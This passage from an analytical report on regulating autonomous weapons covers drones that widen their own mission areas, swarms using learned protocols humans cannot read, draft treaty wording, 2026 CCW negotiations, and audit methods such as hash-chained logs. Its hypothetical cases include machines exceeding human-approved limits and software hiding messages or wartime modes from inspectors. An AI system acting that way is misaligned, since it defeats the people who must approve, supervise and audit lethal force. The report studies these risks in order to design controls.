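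An officer couldn't follow the conversation live even with perfect translation. At ten words each, 480 messages a minute come to 4,800 words a minute, many times faster than anyone can read. The officer would need software to pick out the few messages that matter, and could miss whatever the software left out.

Engineers could avoid part of this problem by using a learned code only where little depends on it. For example, drones might use one to keep their distance from each other, while detections, task claims and abort orders stay in a designed format. The bomber's software would have to accept targets only in that format, and training would have to be unable to change this rule. The group would lose whatever advantage a learned code has for describing targets, but an officer investigating why the bomber had attacked could read the message that gave it the target.

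## What a prohibition could say

An army can choose to keep target messages in a designed format. A treaty could require this, but careless wording would also outlaw radio links that save lives. A rule on self-deployment carries a similar risk, since even a drone operating as ordered usually has to leave its approved area to fly home.

For either concern, states could ban a capability, ban a type of conduct, require fresh human authorisation or require technical limits. Four cases help to show how these rules differ:

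- **Missile:** An officer fires an anti-ship missile at an enemy frigate. The frigate turns, and a patrol aircraft's radar automatically sends the missile its new position.
- **Recall:** An operator recalls a drone that is out of radio range, and a second drone relays the order.
- **Neighbouring sector:** An armed drone finds nothing in its sector, so its software sends it to hunt in the next one, which no person has assessed.
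- **Swarm:** Eight drones use a learned protocol to divide targets among themselves inside an approved area.

Delegates to the expert group ran a similar exercise in 2026, testing the law on realistic battlefield scenarios in workshops (UNODA, 2026). Few governments would want to ban the missile or the recall, and the neighbouring-sector drone is clearly a case of self-deployment. The swarm is harder to judge because its drones stay where a person sent them.

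### Rules on self-deployment

| Rule | Missile | Recall | Neighbouring sector | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: no weapon that can widen its own mission limits | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful to own, even if it never moves | Unlawful to own if the drones can widen their limits |
| Conduct: no hunting or attacking outside the limits a person approved | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful once the drone hunts there | Lawful |
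| Authorisation: no hunting or attacking outside the limits until a person has assessed and approved new ones | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful after approval | Lawful |
| Technical limits: a mechanism must block attacks outside the limits | Lawful with such a mechanism | Lawful | The mechanism blocks the attack | Lawful if no message can alter the mechanism |

A capability ban would apply earliest, before a weapon has hurt anyone, but it is hard to decide what a weapon is capable of. An operator can send a drone to the next sector by giving it new coordinates, and a software update might let the drone choose them itself. A ban on anything a weapon could do after an update would cover almost every armed drone with an autopilot. If the ban covers only the installed software, a state can keep the forbidden version on a server until war breaks out.

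The expert group also uses a capability test, but only to determine which weapons the other rules apply to. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair said on 4 September 2026 that the group's characterisation of autonomous weapons depends on what a system "is capable of" and not on its purpose or primary function. A broad test does little harm in this role, and it prevents a state from escaping the rules by calling a weapon defensive. In a prohibition, the same test would outlaw every weapon that met it.

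The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has a narrower test. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions, and it exempts blindness that other military lasers cause incidentally. Similar wording would not cover ordinary autopilots. But a manufacturer could plausibly describe software that picks the next sector as navigation software, while a laser built to blind people would be much harder to describe innocently.

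A ban on conduct addresses the harm more directly, but its drafters have to decide what the commander must have known. If an enemy used false satellite signals to lure a munition outside its limits, a ban on every attack outside those limits would make the commander a violator for an error the enemy caused. A ban that applied only to commanders who knew their weapon would stray would favour those who never checked whether it would. Requiring commanders to take all feasible steps to keep a weapon within its limits avoids both problems. The ban should also cover searching for targets outside those limits, because an armed drone on the wrong side of a border can start a crisis without firing.

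An authorisation rule is more flexible. If a missile launcher drives across the boundary and the radio link works, an officer can look at the new area and approve the pursuit. But approval could become a formality if an officer approves every sector in the country before take-off, or presses "yes" on forty requests an hour. The rule would therefore have to require an assessment as well as an approval, treat silence as a refusal, and forbid a computer from answering for the officer.

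Sari (2026) makes a legal argument that supports fresh authorisation. It divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status and singling out the person or object. Nobody can single out a target before the weapon has found it, so a commander cannot fulfil the whole duty at activation. This argument also applies inside the approved area. Few autonomous weapons would remain lawful if the argument required a person to verify every target, but Sari considers how operators and machines might share the four parts.

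Technical limits work even when the link is down or the operator isn't watching, though spoofing or a faulty clock can defeat them. A geofence with a radius of 500 km would satisfy a law that required only a geofence, so the limits have to match what a person assessed.

States could combine the rules in wording such as this:

*A weapon must not hunt for or attack targets outside the area, period, target types and scale of force that a person has assessed and approved. Only a person may widen these limits. The weapon must stop attacking if it cannot establish that it is still within them.*

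The missile passes this test because it is still pursuing the frigate the officer chose. The recalled drone also passes, because it is flying home rather than hunting, but the neighbouring-sector drone fails. The last sentence would also stop a group of munitions that share a strike limit if jamming prevented them from counting each other's strikes.

### Why a ban on all machine-to-machine communication would go too far

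A ban on all messages between machines would cover learned protocols. It would also cover the update to the missile, and losing that update could make the attack more dangerous for civilians. The missile would have to search wherever the frigate could have sailed since launch, as the Tomahawk of the 1980s did, and select a ship without human input, possibly a ferry.

Identifying friendly forces also depends on machines exchanging messages. An air-defence system sends a coded radio challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends the correct reply automatically. If a person had to compose each reply, the answer might come too late. A missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because it may be civilian or have a broken transponder, but without these exchanges crews would probably shoot down more of their own side's aircraft.

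Abort orders start with a person, but they pass through computers and sometimes through other drones. When one drone relays a recall order to another, no person stands between them, so the ban would forbid the relay. It would also forbid a computer at headquarters from automatically recalling every drone when a ceasefire begins.

Even this sweeping ban would miss some coordination. Russia's V2U drones, which watch the colours of each other's wings, need no radio messages to take over a missing drone's target. Narrower rules would treat the test cases differently:

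| Rule | Missile | Recall | Neighbouring sector | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: no weapon that can use a learned protocol | Lawful | Lawful | Not covered | Unlawful, whatever the drones use the code for |
| Conduct: no attack that relies on a message the weapon's owner cannot interpret | Lawful | Lawful | Not covered, unless such a message sent the drone there | Unlawful if the code conveys targets |
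| Authorisation: no attack based on a machine's report until a person has approved the report | Unlawful unless a person approves each update | Lawful | Not covered if the drone acts on its own sensors | Lawful if a person approves each target in readable form |
| Technical limits: messages about attacks must use a documented format, and the receiver must reject any that exceed its limits | Lawful | Lawful | The drone rejects another machine's order to go there, but its own software could still send it | Lawful only if the code serves other purposes, such as keeping the drones apart |

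None of these rules reliably stops the neighbouring-sector drone, because it can redeploy itself without receiving any message. States that fear both self-deployment and machine-to-machine communication would need rules against each.

Narrower wording on communication might read:

*If a message between machines can cause an attack, or change its target, place, time or force, the state using the weapon must be able to establish what the message means from a specification that people wrote. No message from a machine may widen the limits that a person approved.*

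This prohibition allows encryption, because the state has the key. A rule against messages that "people cannot read" might not, since nobody else can read encrypted messages. This prohibition also allows weapons that use machine learning to recognise objects. If a neural network classifies an object as a tank and transmits the designed code for "tank", people can read the message, even if they cannot fully explain how the network classified the object.

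The swarm could still use a learned protocol to avoid collisions, but not to assign targets. But a state might argue that the eight drones are one weapon, so their messages are internal signals, not communication between machines. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would give this argument some support, because it describes an autonomous weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". That description is useful when one drone finds a target and another bombs it, because a state cannot avoid the rules by dividing the job between them. The prohibition would have to cover messages between physically separate units, whether or not they belong to one system, so that the description does not create a loophole for learned protocols.

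Drafters would also have to define "message". A definition limited to radio signals would exclude visual ones, such as coloured wings. If the definition covered everything one machine can observe about another, a drone that swerved to avoid its neighbour would have received a message. A closer definition would cover signals intended for another machine, whether by designers or through training, but training has no intentions and can turn an ordinary movement into a signal by accident. A limit on what the receiving weapon may do avoids this problem, because it applies whatever prompted the weapon to act.

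### What existing texts cover

The expert group's elements contain the closest thing to an agreed rule on self-deployment. The December 2025 clause against weapons that significantly modify their own mission parameters seems to have remained in the version the group adopted on 4 September 2026. Türkiye stated for the record that day that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand.

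The day before, the group's chair had replaced terms such as "substantially", which he considered ambiguous, with "material", according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). "Material" is probably not much clearer. Crossing a boundary by one kilometre is a material change for the people in a village there, but an army could call it a minor correction.

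In the same revision, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations found "shall" too much like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Human Rights Watch adds that the adopted text also lost its references to design and development, so it offers little basis for a capability ban.

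The treatment of the swarm changed too. The July 2026 draft required traceability and explainability, which might have covered a learned protocol. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep this requirement, but the final text dropped it. In a September speech to the review conference's preparatory committee, the chair described what was left as a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances (transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). A swarm that reliably stays in its area and attacks only tanks might meet this requirement even if nobody can read its messages.

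The elements probably do not cover the missile at all, because the officer chose the frigate. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the weapon makes its own choice. Under the group's characterisation, a weapon is autonomous only if it chooses within a category.

The ICRC position paper, first published in October 2025, goes further than the elements. It would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, such as those that use machine learning to change how they function after activation. This would cover a swarm that keeps inventing its code during the mission. It is less certain to cover a swarm whose code testers had frozen and studied, because they might be able to predict the swarm's behaviour without translating every message.

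For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as effective supervision and deactivation. In its August working paper, it proposed also restricting these weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This restriction would reduce the harm if the neighbouring-sector drone exceeded its other limits, because the drone could not attack lorries. But a strike on a radar in the next valley could still kill a family living beside it.

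The ICRC also proposed banning weapons "designed or used in such a manner" that a person's presence triggers them. This wording combines a capability ban with a conduct ban. Applied to self-deployment, it would cover both a weapon whose software was written to choose new areas and a drone whose boundary an officer deliberately left blank.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 contains a rule much like the combined wording above. Its 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of their commanders and operators. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time, so it would have restricted the neighbouring-sector drone less. Under the 2023 version, the drone has to stop or get operator input, unless the commander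 intended to let it roam.

This exception matters because the directive sets no maximum area or duration. The directive is also a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the 2023 version was still current in June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update to account for AI's growing abilities.

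The update may loosen or tighten the limits. Trump's memo calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. But the military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under an authorisation rule, the officer would have to approve a new area before the weapon acted there, so monitoring would not be enough. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

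Congress could make limits harder to change by putting them into law. Senator Schiff has introduced a bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, that would create design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons.

### What mine law offers

States have previously set exact limits on weapons that act without their users. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 prohibits unanchored automatic contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss their mark.

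The rule on anchored mines closely resembles a rule on self-deployment. A crew chooses where to anchor a mine, and the mine must no longer be able to explode if it leaves that place. Nobody has to prove that the mine was designed to drift or that the crew knew it would.

The one-hour limit for unanchored mines would be far too long for a drone. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts about 3.7 km in an hour, while a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 100 km. To keep the drone within 3.7 km of the point where its operator lost control, the limit would have to be a little over two minutes. A treaty could therefore limit distance instead of time, or set different time limits for slow and fast weapons.

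The convention also shows how specific wording can become outdated. It covers mines that explode on contact, so read literally, it does not cover later mines that respond to a vessel's magnetic field or sound, such as CAPTOR. A treaty that named today's methods of training learned protocols might have the same problem within a few years.

The CCW's Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, sets maximum failure rates for mines. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. The same figures apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas.

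If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, but no more than ten may still work after 120 days. If exactly 10% fail, the backup, self-deactivation, must then disable at least 99% of those. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery.

The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons mentions self-destruction and self-deactivation but gives no figures, so a state could comply with a mechanism that fails one time in three. Figures from mine law would be a starting point, though a 10% failure rate looks high for a weapon that can fly to a town. As a concession to military practice, the mine protocol requires comparable mechanisms in scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rate for them. Governments could easily demand a similar exception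 for their most valuable drones.

### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's parties had a chance to begin work on binding rules when they met in Geneva from 16 November. The expert group had finished its elements, and by September, 76 states supported negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the treaty, a majority of its 128 parties. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch (2026) explained that campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

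Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, according to WFTV. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's president, some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

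The choice of verb matters less than whether the instrument will be binding, which the mandate leaves open. The expert group is to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The group could produce a strong text that isn't binding or a weak one that is. It works by consensus, so a state that opposes a binding protocol can block a recommendation for one.

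Russia led the resistance and stalled from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that relies on The Guardian. In September, Russia had repeated its 2024 argument that existing law is enough.

The United States hesitated to accept a binding protocol, but diplomats told The Guardian that its delegates, unlike Russia's, tried to reach consensus. Activists accused both countries of blocking stronger language. Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

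The position of several European governments is less clear. Antena 3 lists European states among those that supported or were open to a new protocol, but also names Britain, France and Germany among those that opposed binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. These three may still have been willing to accept a protocol.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Those states could take the subject to another forum, as supporters of a cluster munitions ban did before agreeing a treaty in 2008. A treaty made that way could have stricter wording, but Russia and other military powers might not join it.

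The expert group could address self-deployment by making its existing clause on mission parameters more precise, but it would have to add new text to cover learned protocols.

### Checking whether states comply

Older arms control agreements often limit things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and launchers. But software that lets a drone choose its next sector need not change the drone's appearance, weight or warhead, so an inspector could not detect it by examining the outside.

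Inspecting the software would help, but governments are reluctant to allow it. Türkiye said in September that nobody should read the elements as requiring states to share source code or training data. Its concern is understandable, because an opponent who learned how a drone recognises targets would learn how to deceive it.

Even if a state admitted inspectors and they approved its drones' software, the state could send an update to 1,000 drones by radio the next day. The inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved version and later compare it with the software on the drones, but they would need access to the drones, and the state could restore the approved version before they arrived. Records that reveal tampering would make the changes harder to hide.

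Inspectors could also test a drone's behaviour by sending it to an empty sector and observing whether it moves to the next one. This would expose a drone that always does so, but not one that does so only in a hidden wartime mode. If the software had 20 on/off settings, testing all 1,048,576 combinations would take about 20 years at ten minutes per flight.

A learned protocol is even harder to detect from outside. An intelligence service that intercepts a swarm's traffic gets encrypted signals, which look much the same whether they carry a table of coordinates or a code that nobody can interpret. The state that owns the swarm could decrypt recorded messages from an exercise and explain them with its specification, but that would prove compliance only in the exercise it chose to show.

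A conduct ban is harder to enforce than it first appears, because other states can see where a bomb fell but not which area the commander had approved. If a drone strikes a neighbouring sector, its owner can claim that an officer extended the approved area five minutes earlier. Investigators would need the owner's records to disprove this.

Physical limits are easier to check than software. A battery that runs out after 20 minutes ends a drone's flight whatever its latest software update contains, although the state could fit a larger one. Inspectors can also test a sample of self-destruct mechanisms. To be 95% confident that no more than 10% fail, they would need 29 tests in a row without a failure. To show with the same confidence that no more than one in 1,000 fails, they would need 2,995.

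A separate backup reduces the testing needed. If at most 10% of the self-destruct mechanisms and 1% of the backups fail, and the two fail independently, both will fail in at most one weapon in 1,000. Inspectors would need 29 successful tests of the mechanism and 299 of the backup to reach 95% confidence in each limit. If the failures are not independent, for example because cold weather stops both devices, the real rate could be far higher.

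The CCW has no inspectors. Amended Protocol II relies on annual reports, meetings and each state's duty to prevent and punish violations, and the December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons also leaves investigations to states. Supporters of a ban can point to the 1995 prohibition of blinding lasers as evidence that a rule can work without inspectors. The ICRC counts it among the most effective of its kind, because states agreed to it before armies had widely developed or used the weapon.

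The ban on blinding lasers is only a partly reassuring precedent. Armies gave up little by accepting it, because they had other ways of doing what a blinding laser would have done. Self-deployment offers an advantage when an enemy jams the radio, and a state that renounced it could regain it with a software update. A prohibition would still affect what companies openly sell, what allies agree to use together and what officers may lawfully order, but it would give much less assurance that a determined opponent didn't have the software ready to install.

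## What records and audits can establish

An audit compares a system and its records with stated rules. It can take place before a weapon enters service, at intervals afterwards, or after a mission, when the findings may inform an inquiry into a particular incident. For example, a state's own auditors could check whether an officer extended a drone's approved area before it attacked, if the drone and its operator's console recorded the relevant data at the time.

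### What the weapon has to record

To detect self-deployment, an auditor has to compare what people authorised with what the weapon did. The console would have to record who gave each authorisation, when, and which area, period, target types and number of strikes it covered. It would also have to record later human commands, including refusals. The weapon would record the mission limits actually loaded into it, because a typing error can load a different area from the one an officer approved. It would also record its software version, position and the time, the sensor readings that led it to treat something as a target, and every message it sent or received.

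Suppose an officer approved a drone's move into the neighbouring sector at 10:43 and the drone attacked there at 10:45. On those two records alone, the attack was authorised. But if the position log shows that the drone crossed the boundary and started searching at 10:41, it redeployed itself two minutes before the approval. If the console's clock and the drone's clock could be three minutes apart, the auditor can't tell whether the approval or the crossing came first.

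The table gives a test for each rule that a treaty might contain.

| Rule | Auditor's test | What a missing record means |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hunts and attacks only within approved limits | Plot where it searched and attacked, check times and target types, and count the strikes | The weapon may have strayed, if the gap was long enough |
| Only a person may widen the limits | Match each change in the loaded limits to an earlier human authorisation | If no authorisation exists, the owner should have to prove that a person made the change |
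| The weapon stops attacking if it cannot establish that it is within its limits | Find when its position or clock became too uncertain, and check that attacks stopped | Without estimates of the error, a weapon that obeyed looks the same as one that was lucky |
| People can establish the meaning of any message that can cause an attack | Decode the messages before each attack, then change them one at a time in a simulator | If nothing on record explains the attack, an unlogged message may have caused it |
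| No machine's message may widen the limits | Send such messages in a test, and search mission logs for limits that changed after a message | If a receiver logged a message and no sender did, it may have come from an enemy or from a drone with a faulty log |
| The weapon runs only approved software | Compare its digital fingerprint with the approved one before and after the mission | Nobody knows whether earlier tests apply to the software that flew |

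Some gaps in a drone's position log are too short for the drone to have crossed its boundary and returned. If a drone with a top speed of 100 km/h was 5 km inside its boundary before and after a gap, it would have needed at least six minutes to reach the boundary and return, so it could not have crossed during a two-minute gap. If it was only 1 km inside, it could have reached the boundary and returned in 72 seconds.

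A gap in a weapon's records does not prove a violation, since a broken memory chip and a deliberate deletion can look the same. But if gaps had no consequences, a state could benefit from losing inconvenient records. A treaty could require the owner to take that type of weapon out of service until engineers had found the cause. This would discourage states from losing records without anyone having to accuse them of deletion.

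Auditors can find some unlogged messages by comparing the sender's log with the recipient's. This fails if both drones run software that leaves out the same messages. A separate radio receiver could then help by counting transmissions, even if it cannot decode them. If it counts 12,000 transmissions from a group of drones whose logs contain 11,400, the auditor knows that 600 are missing.

### Sealing records with a hash chain

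An owner could also keep every record but alter its contents. Engineers can detect such changes with a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte number. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data that gives the same one.

A hash chain seals each record together with the one before it:

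h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

Here m(i) is record number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the resulting seal. A short log would work like this:

1. At activation, the console gives the drone a starting value, h(0).
2. The drone stores m(1), "10:00, officer 12 approves sector A", and calculates h(1) from h(0) and m(1).
3. It stores m(2), "10:41, position 1 km outside sector A", and calculates h(2) from h(1) and m(2).
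4. It stores m(3), "10:45, bomb released", and calculates h(3) from h(2) and m(3). It sends h(3) to an auditor, who keeps it.

If someone later changes m(2) to "position inside sector A", h(2) comes out differently when the auditor repeats the calculation. This changes h(3), which no longer matches the auditor's copy. Deleting m(2), or swapping it with m(3), would also cause a mismatch.

The auditor's copy is essential because the hash function is public, so without that copy the forger could recalculate h(2) and h(3) and present a chain with no visible break. Any records made after the auditor last received a seal can still be altered undetected. If the drone sends a seal every minute, the owner can rewrite at most the last minute of records without being caught. Frequent seals also help the auditor find where a change occurred, though they cannot restore the original record.

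The chain protects false records as well as true ones. If spoofing causes a drone to record the wrong position, the chain will still be intact years later. A message that the drone never logged leaves no break either, because the next record joins the previous one, so software designed to hide its messages could produce an unbroken chain.

Engineers can make it harder to leave events out of the log by giving the recorder its own connection to the radio and sensors, so that the mission software doesn't control what gets logged. They can also record satellite and inertial positions separately. If the two suddenly disagree by 10 km, an auditor has reason to suspect spoofing, although the comparison doesn't show which position was right.

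### Gubrud and Altmann's "glass box"

States might accept outside checks more readily if they could prove that a record was genuine without handing it over immediately. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to do this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who campaign on the subject. They wanted to ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming projectiles, and to keep remotely controlled weapons legal. Because they thought it almost impossible to verify that software had no autonomous mode, they focused on showing afterwards that a person had ordered each attack.

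The state would keep a detailed record of the moments before and during each attack order. The record would include the video and data the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands the console received. It would also include identity codes for the operator and the commander, perhaps stored in physical keys required to operate the weapon.

A "glass box" on the console, with hardware and software open to inspection, would store only a hash of this record and the time of the order. A second box on the weapon would detect the shot, record its time and receive the hash from the console. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes and check both boxes. If the weapon fired before the console issued the order, that order could not have caused the shot.

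If another state later alleged an illegal attack, the owner could produce its record and the organisation could compare it with the hash. Until then, the organisation's database would hold hashes, which Gubrud and Altmann call "strings of gibberish", so anyone who broke into it would find no video, coordinates or technical details.

A hash hides the contents of a long video, but short records need extra protection. If a record contained only a position on a grid of a million squares, an intruder could hash all million possibilities and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the owner keeps the number secret until disclosure.

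If a state sealed a record with a single hash, an inspector would need the whole record to check it. To allow partial disclosure, the state could hash the video, coordinates, commands and identity codes separately, each with its own random number, and then hash the list of results. It could later reveal the commands and prove that they belonged to the sealed record while keeping the video secret.

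The proposal would need changes to detect self-deployment. In an autonomous attack, no person orders the strike on each target, so the first seal would have to cover the activation and its mission limits. Each later change to those limits would need its own seal. Linking the seals in a chain would preserve their order and expose deletions, which separate hashes do not do.

Gubrud and Altmann presented a conceptual sketch rather than a tested system. They assumed that states would accept inspections and monitoring devices if the costs and the information revealed were limited. The records they proposed are also much better evidence that an operator gave a command than that the operator thought about it. A video of the operator's hand on a button, for example, cannot show whether the operator had weighed the danger to a nearby village.

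### Finding the message that matters

Suppose 200 drones each send ten 200-byte messages a second. In an hour, they send 7.2 million messages, or 1.44 gigabytes. A cheap memory card could hold them all, but a person reading one message a second would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

Sending this log home during the mission would be difficult too. A one-megabit-per-second radio link would need 3.2 hours to transmit one hour of messages. It could transmit a 32-byte seal in under a millisecond, so the drones could send seals as they flew and keep the full log on board.

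An auditor could find common faults by reading a random sample of the messages. If one message in 1,000 broke the rules, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation, and reading the sample would take 50 minutes. If only one message in the whole hour broke the rules, the same sample would have a one in 2,400 chance of including it, so sampling is a very poor way to find a single message that sent a drone into the wrong valley.

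Working backwards from an event is usually more efficient. If a drone crossed its boundary, the auditor could start with the messages the drone received in the previous ten seconds. With eight neighbours in range, there would be about 800 messages, which would take 13 minutes to read. But the message that caused the crossing may have arrived half an hour earlier and changed the drone's plan without immediately changing its behaviour.

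If engineers have designed the format, software can check all 7.2 million messages for unknown senders, fields that don't fit the specification, and target coordinates outside the approved area. But it would miss a false battery reading that the drones had learned to use as a request for help, unless an auditor thought to compare the readings with the battery sensor's record.

With a learned protocol, the software would have to estimate which messages look suspicious. Suppose 20 messages broke the rules, and the software found 19 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The auditor would have about 7,200 false alarms to review, or about 380 flagged messages for every violation found. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 120 hours. A stricter threshold for flagging messages would save time but miss more violations, and errors in translating the code would increase both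 false alarms and missed violations.

### Records that do not come back

A loitering munition destroys its memory when it hits its target, so the record most likely to be lost is that of its last few seconds, which would show what its sensors detected and whether it was still within its limits.

Auditors can draw the wrong conclusions from surviving logs. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, of which 60 attack and are destroyed along with their logs, while 40 find nothing and return. If all 40 surviving logs show that the munitions stayed in their areas, the auditor has still learned nothing about the 60 that attacked. Those may have been more likely to leave their areas, for example because they followed moving targets.

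Jamming causes a similar problem because it stops the weapon from sending records or seals home while nobody can supervise it, when an auditor would most want them. In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the console also sends its hash to the weapon over the link that jamming blocks. Their second glass box would survive on a drone that fires a missile and flies home, but a munition that explodes on its target would destroy it.

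A munition could transmit a short final record before it dives, with its position, the time, the target type, the software version and the latest seal. A 200-byte record would take less than two milliseconds to send over a one-megabit-per-second link. However, the transmission might help the enemy locate the munition, and a jammer could block it. A second drone close enough to receive the record could store it and bring it back, but a ban on all machine-to-machine messages would remove this useful source of evidence.

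Engineers could build a recorder that survives the munition's impact, like the flight recorders on airliners. It would add weight, and the enemy might recover it first. Encryption can protect its contents if the munition carries only the key that encrypts the data and headquarters keeps the key that decrypts it.

When no final record survives, auditors can still check the authorisation, the limits people loaded and the software fingerprint taken before launch. They can also look for unusually high rates of missing records. If tests predicted that 5% of final records would fail to arrive and one unit loses 60%, its commanders should have to explain the difference, which heavy jamming may have caused.

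### Audits before a weapon enters service

Checking a weapon before its first mission avoids many of these difficulties, because testers can control and repeat the conditions. The basis for legal review is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.

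To assess self-deployment, lawyers need engineers to show them what the weapon does when its instructions don't cover the situation. Testers could give it an empty search area, a false position, a dead radio link and an order from another machine to cross the boundary. They should also test the recorder by producing 1,000 known events and counting how many appear correctly in the log. Otherwise, auditors may treat an empty log as evidence that nothing happened.

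Simulators let testers run many more missions than they could fly, but a simulator contains only the conditions its designers thought of. Stop Killer Robots has cautioned against relying on "realistic simulations". The July 2026 draft of the expert group's elements called for testing in realistic and variable environments, a requirement the ICRC considered essential for meaningful human control.

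A software update can make a weapon's original legal review obsolete. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would have states review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant". The deletion would prevent a developer from avoiding review by calling a change minor, but it could also require legal review of trivial changes.

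If each of ten updates lets a drone stray another 100 metres beyond its boundary before it turns back, no single update looks important, but together they let it stray another kilometre. Reviewers can catch such accumulated changes by comparing each new version with the last one they approved rather than with the previous update. Automated tests could check every update, and lawyers could review the weapon again whenever a change affects limits, targets or messages that can lead to an attack.

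A weapon that learns during a mission is harder to review. If it adjusts its neural network once a minute for an hour, it will have used 60 new versions that no reviewer has seen. The software fingerprint has to include the network's learned values, because the program around them may stay the same when they change. Freezing those values at activation would keep the tested version in use. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer on US policy, the Pentagon requires renewed testing if machine learning changes how a system operates.

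AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability* quotes André Oboler, an Australian law academic, on commercial software companies that release products and "alter things on the fly". He considers it critical that people can audit automated decisions and that AI can explain how it reached them. But an explanation the software generates afterwards is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, because it can be plausible and still wrong.

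### What states have agreed to

The December 2025 draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, in addition to meeting their existing legal obligations. It encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It required internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations, but it did not require states to keep particular logs or admit outside auditors.

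Türkiye's statement on 4 September 2026 indicates that the paragraph on legal reviews had been changed to say "must" by then. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the change on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. The stronger verb may therefore change little for states outside the protocol.

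The group strengthened that verb but dropped the provisions on traceability. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, urged states to keep those provisions and measures to promote accountability. Two days later, the chair said that he had tried to save the terms in that paragraph by adding clarifications, but some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of humanitarian law.

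He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon into a duty to ensure that they can understand it, because actual understanding is hard to guarantee. An auditor would test the original duty by questioning operators, but the revised one might require only a clear manual and adequate training, even if a particular officer had understood neither.

Auditing is harder still because there is no common standard for human involvement. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. An auditor can check whether a drone left a 5 km circle, but good faith depends on what an officer knew and believed. Records of the information on the officer's screen would help, though they cannot show whether the officer read it. Russia repeated at a preparatory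 meeting in September that it wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Under that approach, two national auditors could reach opposite conclusions from identical logs because their governments had set different rules.

### Who does the auditing

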